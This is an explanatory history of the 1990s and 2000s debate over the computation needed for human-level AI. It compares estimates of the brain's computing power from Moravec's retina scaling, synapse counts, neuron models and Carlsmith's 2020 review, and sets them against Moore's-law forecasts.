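# Brain-Scale or Evolution-Scale Computation: The 2000s Debate over What Human-Level AI Would Cost

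## What the disagreement was about

Around 2000, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and a small community of enthusiasts who followed their work online disagreed about how much computation it would take to build a machine with human-level intelligence, one that could do the range of intellectual work a person can. Some used the speed of the human brain as a guide. Others thought the far larger amount of trial and error that evolution went through to produce brains was a better guide. Still others, including one of the founders of the field, thought neither figure was much use because AI was held back by a lack of ideas.

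Most general readers would have met the argument from brain speed first. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that computers executing 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had each published a book on the subject in 1999. In April 2000 both spoke at a Stanford symposium alongside several sceptics. The Foresight Institute's notice *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years.

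Someone who accepted the forecast of computer speed could still doubt that human-level AI would be close once a computer matched the brain. Only some programming might be left to do, or someone might still have to find the right program through a search that could be as long as evolution's.

### Running, training and search

"How much computation" can mean at least three things here. Running computation is the number of operations per second needed to operate a mind once it exists, where an operation is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. Training computation is the total number of operations a system performs while learning, before it is competent. Search computation is the total number of operations used to find a design that can learn or think at all.

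Breadmaking has rough equivalents of all three. The heat an oven must supply while a loaf bakes is like the computation needed to run a human-level AI. The loaves an apprentice ruins before becoming a baker are like the computation needed to train one. The generations of trial and error before anyone had a reliable way to make bread are like the computation needed to search for a design. The oven's heat is easy to measure, but nobody could work out from it how long an apprenticeship lasts, let alone how long it took to invent bread.

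One computer can copy what another has learned. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used this fact to separate training from use. Speech-recognition programs of the time took months or years to train, but every customer's copy arrived fully trained. Moravec expected robots to work the same way, with factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, doing the learning and passing on the results. A builder therefore pays to run every copy but pays for training and search only once, though even that may be prohibitively expensive.

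### Where people argued

Many of the professionals came from two academic fields, robotics and evolutionary computation. Evolutionary computation uses variation and selection to solve problems on computers. The computer scientist John Koza worked on a branch of it called genetic programming, which repeatedly varies computer programs and keeps the ones that perform best. *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (Koza, 2000) presented the method to readers of a mainstream AI magazine.

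Much of the rest of the debate took place within transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the Journal of Transhumanism in early 1998, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*. Its first issue carried Moravec's paper on computer hardware and the brain, which Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper*, advertised on the Extropians mailing list on 23 March. (The journal later became the Journal of Evolution and Technology. Its own history puts the change in November 2004, but Molloy (2001), in *Re: Journal of Evolution and Technology*, was already congratulating the editor on the new name in July 2001.)

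The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) counts Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg among its more thoughtful regulars, but concedes that the quality of such lists varied a lot. Members often discussed the Singularity, the idea that self-improving AI would transform the world within a very short time. Vernor Vinge, the writer who had popularised the idea, joined a long discussion of it on the list in September 1998. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) wrote many of the messages in Hanson's selection from that discussion.

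Some people on the list repeatedly complained that it neglected practical matters, according to *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI. Yudkowsky later started SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a list for the most startling technologies. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant recalls that the big topic on SL4 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the intellectual range of a person.

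### Arguments at cross purposes

People on these lists often answered different questions without noticing. In June 2002, Mike Deering argued on SL4 that the usual estimates of the brain's computing power were too high. Deering wrote that many neurons regulate the body, others are spares, and many circuits are idle when they aren't needed. Deering concluded that the computing power of a $1,000 desktop computer of 2002 would have to double at most three times, an eightfold increase, to reach human-level problem solving.

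In *Re: The Human Brain* (2002), Eugen Leitl disputed nearly all of this and added that, even if the estimate were right, Deering was "completely ignoring the bootstrap issue": it might take a great deal of computing to discover how to do impressive things with a modest amount. Deering had estimated the computing needed to run a human-level AI, while Leitl's last objection was about the computing needed to discover how to build one.

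A similar mismatch followed the Stanford symposium. Linksvayer (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, told the Extropians list what Koza had said there. As Linksvayer understood it, Koza had found that genetic programming needed about 10^15 operations to learn some tiny piece of human perception or intelligence. Koza called this a brain-second because he estimated that a human brain does about that many operations in one second. Linksvayer admitted to being hazy on the details, so the report is weak evidence of Koza's exact argument but good evidence of how a listener understood it. Linksvayer thought the number mostly irrelevant, because a program that has learned something "can be copied infinitely". That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that every copy would need another 10^15 operations, but it leaves open how much computation the first copy of a whole mind would need, which was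 what worried the sceptics.

### Rates, totals and units

Billy Brown, quoted in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium* (Bradbury, 2000), had another answer to Koza. Brown wrote that someone was already building a machine that would perform 10^15 operations per second, and that AI researchers would be able to afford that much computing power within a decade or so.

Here the two figures look the same but measure different things. Koza's 10^15, as Linksvayer reported it, is a total, like the length of a journey. Brown's 10^15 is a rate, like the speed of a car. To get from one to the other, multiply the rate by the time:

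total operations = operations per second × seconds

Brown's machine would finish one of Koza's runs in a second. A personal computer doing 10^8 operations per second would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, which fits the "months" that Linksvayer remembered. Neither number indicates how many such runs it would take to produce a mind.

Someone at Stanford asked Kurzweil and Moravec whether a computer of 2000 could run an intelligent program if people a century later knew how to write one. Both seemed to reply that existing machines lacked the storage and the power. Linksvayer accepted the point about storage but asked why slow hardware wouldn't just give a slow mind. The same arithmetic shows that Linksvayer was right about speed. If the program needed 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's figure for the brain, a machine with enough memory and a speed of 10^9 would still produce a mind,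 but each second of thought would take about 28 hours, making it useless for conversation.

The quantities in this debate are so large that people wrote them as powers of ten. The exponent is the number of zeros, so 10^6 is a million, 10^9 a billion and 10^12 a trillion. Adding one to the exponent makes the number ten times larger, a difference called one "order of magnitude".

Moravec measured speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), so 1,000 MIPS is 10^9 instructions per second and 100 million MIPS is 10^14. Others counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOPs measure total work, and FLOP/s measures the rate. Writers of the time often used "FLOPS" or "ops" for the rate, which could be confusing.

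An instruction and a floating-point operation aren't the same amount of work, and neither has an exact counterpart in a nerve cell. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS depend heavily on the test program and the computer's design. Moravec replied that they were a convenient common notation, and that different tests of recent machines usually agreed to within a factor of two. That may well be true between computers, but Sandberg expected only order-of-magnitude estimates when comparing a computer with a brain. Figures from different writers are comparable only to within a factor of ten or more.

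### Computers and AI around 2000

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) recounts that AI researchers worked for decades on machines of about 1 MIPS, and that their computers got much faster only from about 1990, reaching 1,000 MIPS by 2000. Supercomputers were far faster, but few AI researchers could get time on them. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) reports that the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and that the US Department of Energy had ordered one capable of 10^13 for the year 2000, at a price of $85 million.

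The programs were good at some narrow tasks. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Personal computers could recognise printed text and speech, and experimental vehicles had driven themselves across whole countries with little help. The best indoor robots could navigate office corridors, sometimes for days, before getting confused, but Moravec found that commercial customers wanted six months without a serious mistake. Go programs were still very bad players when McCarthy called this a "scandalous weakness" in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He wrote in the same article that AI was furthest from human level in common sense.

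### Moore's law as people then understood it

Everyone in the debate expected computers to keep getting faster, and they called the trend Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. By the late 1990s people used the name more loosely. Bostrom complained that it was unclear which doubling time the law referred to, or even whether it concerned density or speed, and proposed applying it to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Moravec thought this quantity had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s.

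The assumed doubling time makes a large difference over a few decades. If computing power per dollar doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years.

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 1,000 times | 20 years |
| 18 months | about 100 times | 30 years |
| 24 months | 32 times | 40 years |

Moravec judged the personal computers of 1999 to be a million times too slow to do the job of a human brain, and expected the gap to close in two or three decades. That matches the first two rows. (The million is a round number. Against Moravec's own figure for the brain, a machine of 1,000 MIPS falls short by a factor of only 100,000.)

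Because computing power grows exponentially, a moderate error in estimating the brain's requirements shifts the forecast only slightly. Bostrom estimated that if the brain needed ten times as much computing as expected, the forecast would slip by three to five years. The delay would be much longer if the search for a design required many orders of magnitude more computing than running it. A computation 10^20 times larger requires about 66 more doublings, which would take 66 years at the fastest rate in the table and 133 at the slowest. Bostrom did not trust Moore's law as a guide for more than about fifteen years.

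### The positions

The brain-scale view was that the amount of computation the brain performs is a good guide to how much human-level AI needs. Moravec held this view, as did Bostrom in 1998. The evolution-scale view was that building human-level AI needs a search comparable to the one evolution carried out. Koza's remarks at Stanford suggested this view, and Leitl raised the possibility on SL4. The knowledge-first view was that the computation needed depends on how well the builders understand intelligence, so biological estimates are little help. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held this view, writing in 2007 that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

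Moravec had a long-standing disagreement with McCarthy, his former adviser. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls deciding in the early 1970s, against the orthodoxy of the field, that the available computers were hugely insufficient. The contrast between brain-sized and evolution-sized computing requirements, however, owes much to later histories such as Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Linksvayer, writing days after the symposium, sorted the speakers by how soon they expected intelligent machines, which put Koza on the same side as John Holland, a pioneer of evolutionary computation. But in Linksvayer's account, Holland complained that AI lacked a good theory, which is closer to McCarthy's position than to Koza's.

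Several people don't fit under one heading. In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Leitl (2000) named two bottlenecks, fast enough hardware and a way to program it, and proposed to address the second with an evolutionary search narrowed by findings from neuroscience. Moravec emphasized hardware, but expected engineers to reach human-level robots by retracing the evolution of animal brains in small steps, only much faster. In the July essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) also conceded a lot to McCarthy's side by allowing that existing computers could perhaps run a humanlike intelligence if someone wrote the program in a sufficiently abstract way, but added that devising such a program "might be superhumanly difficult".

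## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec based his estimate of 10^14 operations per second for the human brain on the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball. The retina is part of the brain, and neuroscientists understood it better than almost any other part. Robot vision programs already did some of the same work, so Moravec could estimate how much computing a machine would need to do the retina's job, then scale that up to the whole brain. Others counted the signals that pass between nerve cells, and some of their estimates were a thousand times higher.

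### Scaling up from the retina

The human retina has about 100 million neurons (nerve cells), but only about a million fibres lead from it to the rest of the brain. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image, showing where the brightness changes from one point to the next (an edge) or from one moment to the next (motion). Moravec estimated that the retina gets through about ten of these million-point images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect a single edge or movement. The cost of doing the retina's job is then:

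10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's, and multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 to get 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He admitted that this probably isn't enough to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumed a very efficient program that does the work of a group of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

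Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue's special chips worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and the machine played about as well as Kasparov. The figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which Moravec found plausible. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, added that hardly anyone else could use their brain that efficiently for chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, and a guess of 1/3,000 would have equally supported a figure a hundred times higher.

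The factor of 100,000 is also uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith compared published figures for the retina's weight in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Moravec had cited 0.02 grams, but the researcher Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 0.4 grams. With Sarpeshkar's figure, the brain is only about 4,000 times heavier than the retina, and Moravec's method gives about 4 × 10^12 operations per second.

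### Sandberg's objections and Moravec's replies

In March 1998 Sandberg questioned whether the retina was representative of the rest of the brain. The retina is highly optimised and unusually uniform, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. Sandberg also thought the two tissues were too different for comparing their volumes to mean much, and counted neurons instead.

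Sandberg estimated that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS for the retina by that ratio gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS for the brain, which is ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's figure. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small.

Moravec didn't mention the slip in his reply. He defended using volume, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same amount of material and energy. He therefore expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells.

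He agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another part of the brain if he had a convincing program to compare it with. His estimate could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina must be so thin that it may have evolved to do more computation for its size than average nerve tissue. It could also be too low, because the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so better designs may have evolved there.

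Carlsmith later worked out what happens to Moravec's 10^9 instructions per second for the retina under several ways of scaling it:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Number of synapses (connections between neurons) | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10^14 to 10^15 |
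| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 |

Moravec's 10^14 is towards the top of this range, so the dispute over volume gives little reason to think his estimate was far too low. Sandberg also worried that a given amount of cortex does more than the same amount of retina, and it is harder to limit how much this could raise the estimate. Several retina specialists told Carlsmith they were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. But the retina probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, and it has fewer connections and less feedback.

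### Counting the signals

Bostrom set Moravec's figure beside one from a more direct method. Neurons signal to one another across synapses, and he multiplied the number of synapses by the traffic through each one:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 operations per second, in effect treating each bit as one operation. He considered this figure close to an upper limit. The true value might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer wouldn't need so many copies of the same message.

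Sandberg had offered Moravec a similar count based on cortical columns, small groups of about 100 neurons that he treated as single units. He took the cortex to have about 10^8 columns, each linked to about 1 per cent of the others, for a total of 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second per link and one instruction per signal, that comes to 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. But Sandberg had rounded down the number of columns. His own figures, 30 billion cells in columns of 100, give 3 × 10^8 columns. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the total without rounding would be nearly 10^17.

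Moravec didn't think counts like these were very useful. He replied that the way neurons connect can greatly affect how much useful work each signal does, and that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

Kurzweil used both methods. In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10^16. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he relied more on working models of brain regions and gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16. One model, by the engineer Lloyd Watts, needed about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person can. The brain regions that do this contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which implies about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, used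 about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron, or 10^15 for the whole brain. Kurzweil chose 10^16 to be safe.

Kurzweil had explained the principle in a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. Engineers don't have to model every neuron, he wrote, because they can replace a large cluster of neurons with an algorithm that does the same job, often with far less computation. This extends Moravec's approach to other parts of the brain, and Kurzweil's lowest figure matches Moravec's.

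### Why the figures differ

Moravec estimated the instructions an efficient program would execute to do the brain's job, whereas Bostrom's upper figure is for the signals the brain sends while doing it. In a computer, where engineers know both quantities, the two can differ greatly. Carlsmith gives the example of a graphics chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10^19 per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

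Nobody knows whether the brain has a similar ratio. The example shows only that counting parts can greatly overestimate computing power. Counting can also underestimate it if the parts in the model are too simple to do the job.

Bostrom pointed out that the lower figure depends on replacing a thousand neurons with a short piece of code, which requires knowing what those neurons do. If researchers can't learn that without first building a whole artificial brain, they will be able to use this shortcut only after human-level AI exists. A builder who has to copy the brain neuron by neuron would need something closer to the higher figure.

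Much of the gap between Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates comes from Bostrom's assumption that signals cross each synapse 100 times per second on average. After reviewing later evidence, Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1 per second, and considered an average of 10 possible but 100 very doubtful. With one signal per second, Bostrom's formula gives 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. With 0.1, it gives 2.5 × 10^14, close to Moravec's figure.

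### A factor of a thousand in years

A thousandfold increase in computing power takes ten doublings, or 10 to 20 years at the doubling times people assumed. Using Bostrom's upper figure instead of Moravec's would therefore shift a forecast by that much, with all other assumptions unchanged.

Using doubling times of 12 and 18 months, Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between about 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years to get machines of that power.

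Hardware did pass both figures. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A single chip costing about $10,000 could do 10^14 FLOP/s. At that price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's prediction of brain-level hardware for $1,000 by 2020 was therefore at least ten times too optimistic, or a thousand times if the brain requires his cautious figure of 10^16 FLOP/s.

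### The 2002 argument over inflated estimates

In June 2002, Deering claimed on the SL4 list that human-level problem solving needed a desktop computer at most eight times faster than the ones then on sale. This implied a much lower figure than any of these estimates. If a personal computer did 1,000 MIPS in 2000 and speeds doubled every year, Deering's machine would have done about 32,000 MIPS, roughly 3,000 times less than Moravec's estimate.

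Deering had subtracted the neurons that run the body, but Leitl replied that a humanlike machine would also have to control a body, or at least represent the outside world, and would need about the same share of its computing power to do so. Deering had also described many neurons as spares. Leitl preferred to say that the brain degrades gracefully and can reassign functions after damage, but he pointed out that small injuries can still destroy a whole ability and that a person would notice losing every second or third neuron at random.

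Deering had written that people can lose half their brain with only a slight fall in IQ, and Leitl ridiculed the idea. Later evidence partly supports Deering. Carlsmith cited a study of patients who had surgery to remove or disconnect one side of the brain for severe epilepsy. In 34 of 53 cases, IQ changed by less than 15 points between the operation and the follow-up. But the diseased half may have contributed little before the surgery, and halving the brain would reduce the total only by a factor of two. The cerebellum contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, and a very few people manage without one, but it has only about a tenth of the brain's mass. Carlsmith doubted that leaving out parts of the brain would reduce the total by even a factor of ten, let alone 3,000.

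Deering had a stronger argument against estimates that multiply the number of neurons by their maximum firing rate, since most neurons are quiet most of the time. Leitl called estimates based on the *average* rate "complete hogwash" because they leave out the timing of signals and any processing elsewhere in the cell. He added that estimates by able people had tended to grow as neuroscience advanced. Researchers have since adopted a much lower average firing rate, which reduces the total, but the processing inside cells that Leitl mentioned is still the main reason to think the total might be much higher.

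### Copying a brain in detail

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a detailed model of it on a computer. Emulation is harder than matching human abilities, because it has to produce the right behaviour by the same internal process as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer.

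The roadmap's estimates range from 10^15 to 10^43 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the model includes. The highest estimate, for a model that follows the random behaviour of single molecules, is about 93 doublings above the lowest, or roughly 90 to 190 years of Moore's law.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the computation required by several models of a single neuron, and the differences show why the range is so wide. In one of the simplest models, the neuron builds up charge from incoming current, gradually leaks it, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. This takes 4 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond, so 86 billion of these neurons would need about 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A more realistic model tracks the channels that let charged particles through the cell membrane. At around 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, it would bring the total to nearly 10^17 FLOP/s.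 These totals exclude the computation needed for synapses. Simulating a neuron atom by atom takes so much computation that even one cell cannot currently be simulated for any useful length of time.

One research team has run a simulation approaching human scale, using simple leaky neurons on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits at this scale are now memory and communication speed between chips, rather than raw processing power. Leitl made a similar point in 2002 when he told Deering to remember memory bandwidth. In discussing memory, Moravec and Bostrom considered only how much a machine would need. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, or 10^14 bytes in total, and Bostrom concluded that speed was more likely to be the bottleneck.

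### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. His main method was a count like Bostrom's, but with a much lower firing rate:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

He then allowed between 1 and 100 FLOPs for each signal. One is enough to add the signal's effect to the total in the receiving neuron, while 100 leaves room for more complicated synapses and for learning. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The models he considered for determining whether a neuron fires use between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for 10^11 neurons.

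The brain has other ways of sending signals, including chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith didn't expect them to add much. Most of the chemical signals are slow and affect whole groups of cells at once. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia don't do most of the computing.

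Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He stressed that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on how much is required. The range is easier to defend as sufficient than as necessary, since someone may find a way to do the same tasks with less computation.

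He also redid Moravec's retina calculation using two neural networks that researchers had trained to predict the output of real retinal cells. Moravec had allowed 1,000 calculations per second for each fibre of the optic nerve, but these networks needed roughly 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per fibre. This implies 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Part of the increase comes from retinal functions that Moravec left out. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. But Carlsmith found it hard to believe that these extra functions multiply the required computation by 10,000 or more. The researchers hadn't established how small a network would suffice, and predicting every pulse from a cell may be much harder than extracting the useful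 information from an image. He therefore treated the new figures as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17.

### How much computing one neuron does

Carlsmith thinks the largest remaining uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model whether a neuron fires concerns dendrites, the branches through which the neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can combine signals and produce pulses of their own, which simple models leave out by treating them as passive wires.

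In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed a network with seven layers, which by Carlsmith's calculation uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would require 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 20 million times Moravec's figure. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make a dendrite respond disproportionately to some combinations of signals. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a small network with one hidden layer was enough.

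The branching shape of dendrites gives a reason to expect a much smaller increase. Carlsmith credits the argument to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then uses 10 FLOPs to determine whether it fires, for a total of 1,010. If it instead has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and perform their own 10-FLOP operation before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more of these branches than inputs, so on these assumptions the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

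This works well if the program updates every input at every time step. Carlsmith's main estimate is lower because it counts computation only when a signal arrives, which is rare. Because that estimate is so low, adding 100 or 1,000 branch decisions every millisecond could increase the total by a similar factor.

More recent work has found that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat ones. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, attributes this to their larger, more complicated dendrites and sharper NMDA responses. In its comparison of networks of several depths, each one predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. The networks were again predicting computer models of neurons. Predicting a cell can also take more computation than the cell usefully performs. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which can't do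 the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that even Carlsmith's central figure is too high. Byrnes took the lower end of the evidence on synapses and firing rates, allowed one FLOP per signal, and arrived at 10^13 to 10^14. He argued that this could be reduced further, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a builder who understood the brain's learning method could program it directly without simulating neurons. In a December 2025 update, he compared this with emulating an old games console. A nearly perfect emulator of the 3-megahertz Super Nintendo struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whereas less exact emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

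Byrnes chose 10^14 as a conservative upper limit, which matches Moravec's estimate from 25 years earlier and is about the speed of one high-end gaming graphics card in 2023. He did not justify the factor of 100, and his main doubt was that AI researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and rely on brute force instead. His low figure, like Bostrom's thousand-neuron modules, depends on the builders understanding a great deal about how the brain works.

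Writers who want a single number for the brain must still choose one of these levels of detail. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mentions counting one FLOP each time a neuron, or a connection, could fire, but warns that neurons don't follow simple rules and that timing and chemistry can both matter. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a rough unit called the "brain-equivalent" and treats counts of it as accurate to within a factor of ten. That seems optimistic, since it also accepts that including dendrites, and then slower chemical and glial activity, raises the estimate by orders of magnitude.

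Researchers will need more than faster computers to find out which of these details matter. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had yet built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations, and lack of computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle. By 2025 models of the worm could reproduce some specific behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting much fuller data on worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, whose nervous systems are small enough for researchers to test which biological details a faithful model needs.

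## The argument that brain-equivalent hardware leads to human-level AI

A figure for the brain's computing power doesn't by itself give a date for human-level AI. Moravec got from one to the other with an argument that has three premises:

1. The human brain does the equivalent of about 10^14 operations per second.
2. Past prices allow a forecaster to predict roughly when computers of that power will become affordable.
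3. AI programs improve at the pace at which AI researchers get faster computers.

If all three are true, human-level AI should arrive soon after affordable computers reach 10^14 operations per second. Moravec expected such computers to be in homes before 2030.

The first two premises are about hardware, and only the third involves software. Moravec (1998) stated the third in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power."

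Bostrom made a weaker claim. After a critic accused him of treating processing speed as a measure of intelligence, he replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that he used speed only to estimate what hardware a machine would need to replicate human thinking, and that its intelligence would also depend on its software. On that view, human-level AI requires fast hardware, but hardware may not be what is delaying it.

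### Raw power in the 1970s

Moravec came to his view at Stanford while trying to get a camera-equipped vehicle to steer around obstacles. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) reports that his program took several minutes to process each picture. Testing a change often meant running the program on tens of pictures, which took hours. Many of his ideas for significant improvements would have slowed it by another factor of 10 or 100, and he couldn't reasonably try them because a single test would have taken days or weeks. This suggests a plausible mechanism for the third premise: researchers with slow computers write worse programs because they can do fewer experiments.

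Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, had already estimated the shortfall at a factor of a million, using two methods. The first compared human vision with the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. He assumed that the eye delivers ten million-point pictures per second and that the visual part of the brain applies about a thousand simple operations to each. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations per second, and a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for just one:

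10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million PDP-10s

Moravec then cut this to about 100,000, because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture. His second method was to count how many bits of new information a system can generate per second. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times per second, for a total of 4 × 10^13 bits per second. A PDP-10 could generate at most 8.5 × 10^6. He gave the ratio as about a million, though it is closer to five million.

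In 1976, a large buyer could get a microcomputer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 for $1,000, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years, as manufacturers put microprocessors into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the next five. A brain's worth of computing would then cost $1 million by 1986.

Moravec compared AI with flight. Early inventors struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can learn the details of aerodynamics from bad aeroplanes that fly. Researchers with powerful computers could likewise try crude, wasteful methods and improve the ones that worked. He complained that the most influential people in AI saw their subject as a kind of theoretical physics, in which the machines would be trivial to build once someone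 had found the laws of intelligence. The analogy is a good argument for experiments, but it can't be used to estimate how many crude programs researchers would have to build before they reached human-level AI.

### The evidence in 1998

Two decades later Moravec could point to results. In his 1998 paper Moravec listed what vision programs could do on computers of different speeds:

| Computer speed | What vision programs could do |
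|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complicated grey patches, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the surroundings roughly in three dimensions |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is an extrapolation. Programs of the time did that job in about an hour at 10 MIPS, so a computer a thousand times faster would need a few seconds.

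History also seemed to support his argument. Progress in AI had been disappointing during the decades when researchers used computers of about 1 MIPS, and it picked up when they got faster ones after 1990. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers used the gain to buy cheaper machines of the same speed, going from million-dollar computers in the 1970s to $100,000 ones in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later.

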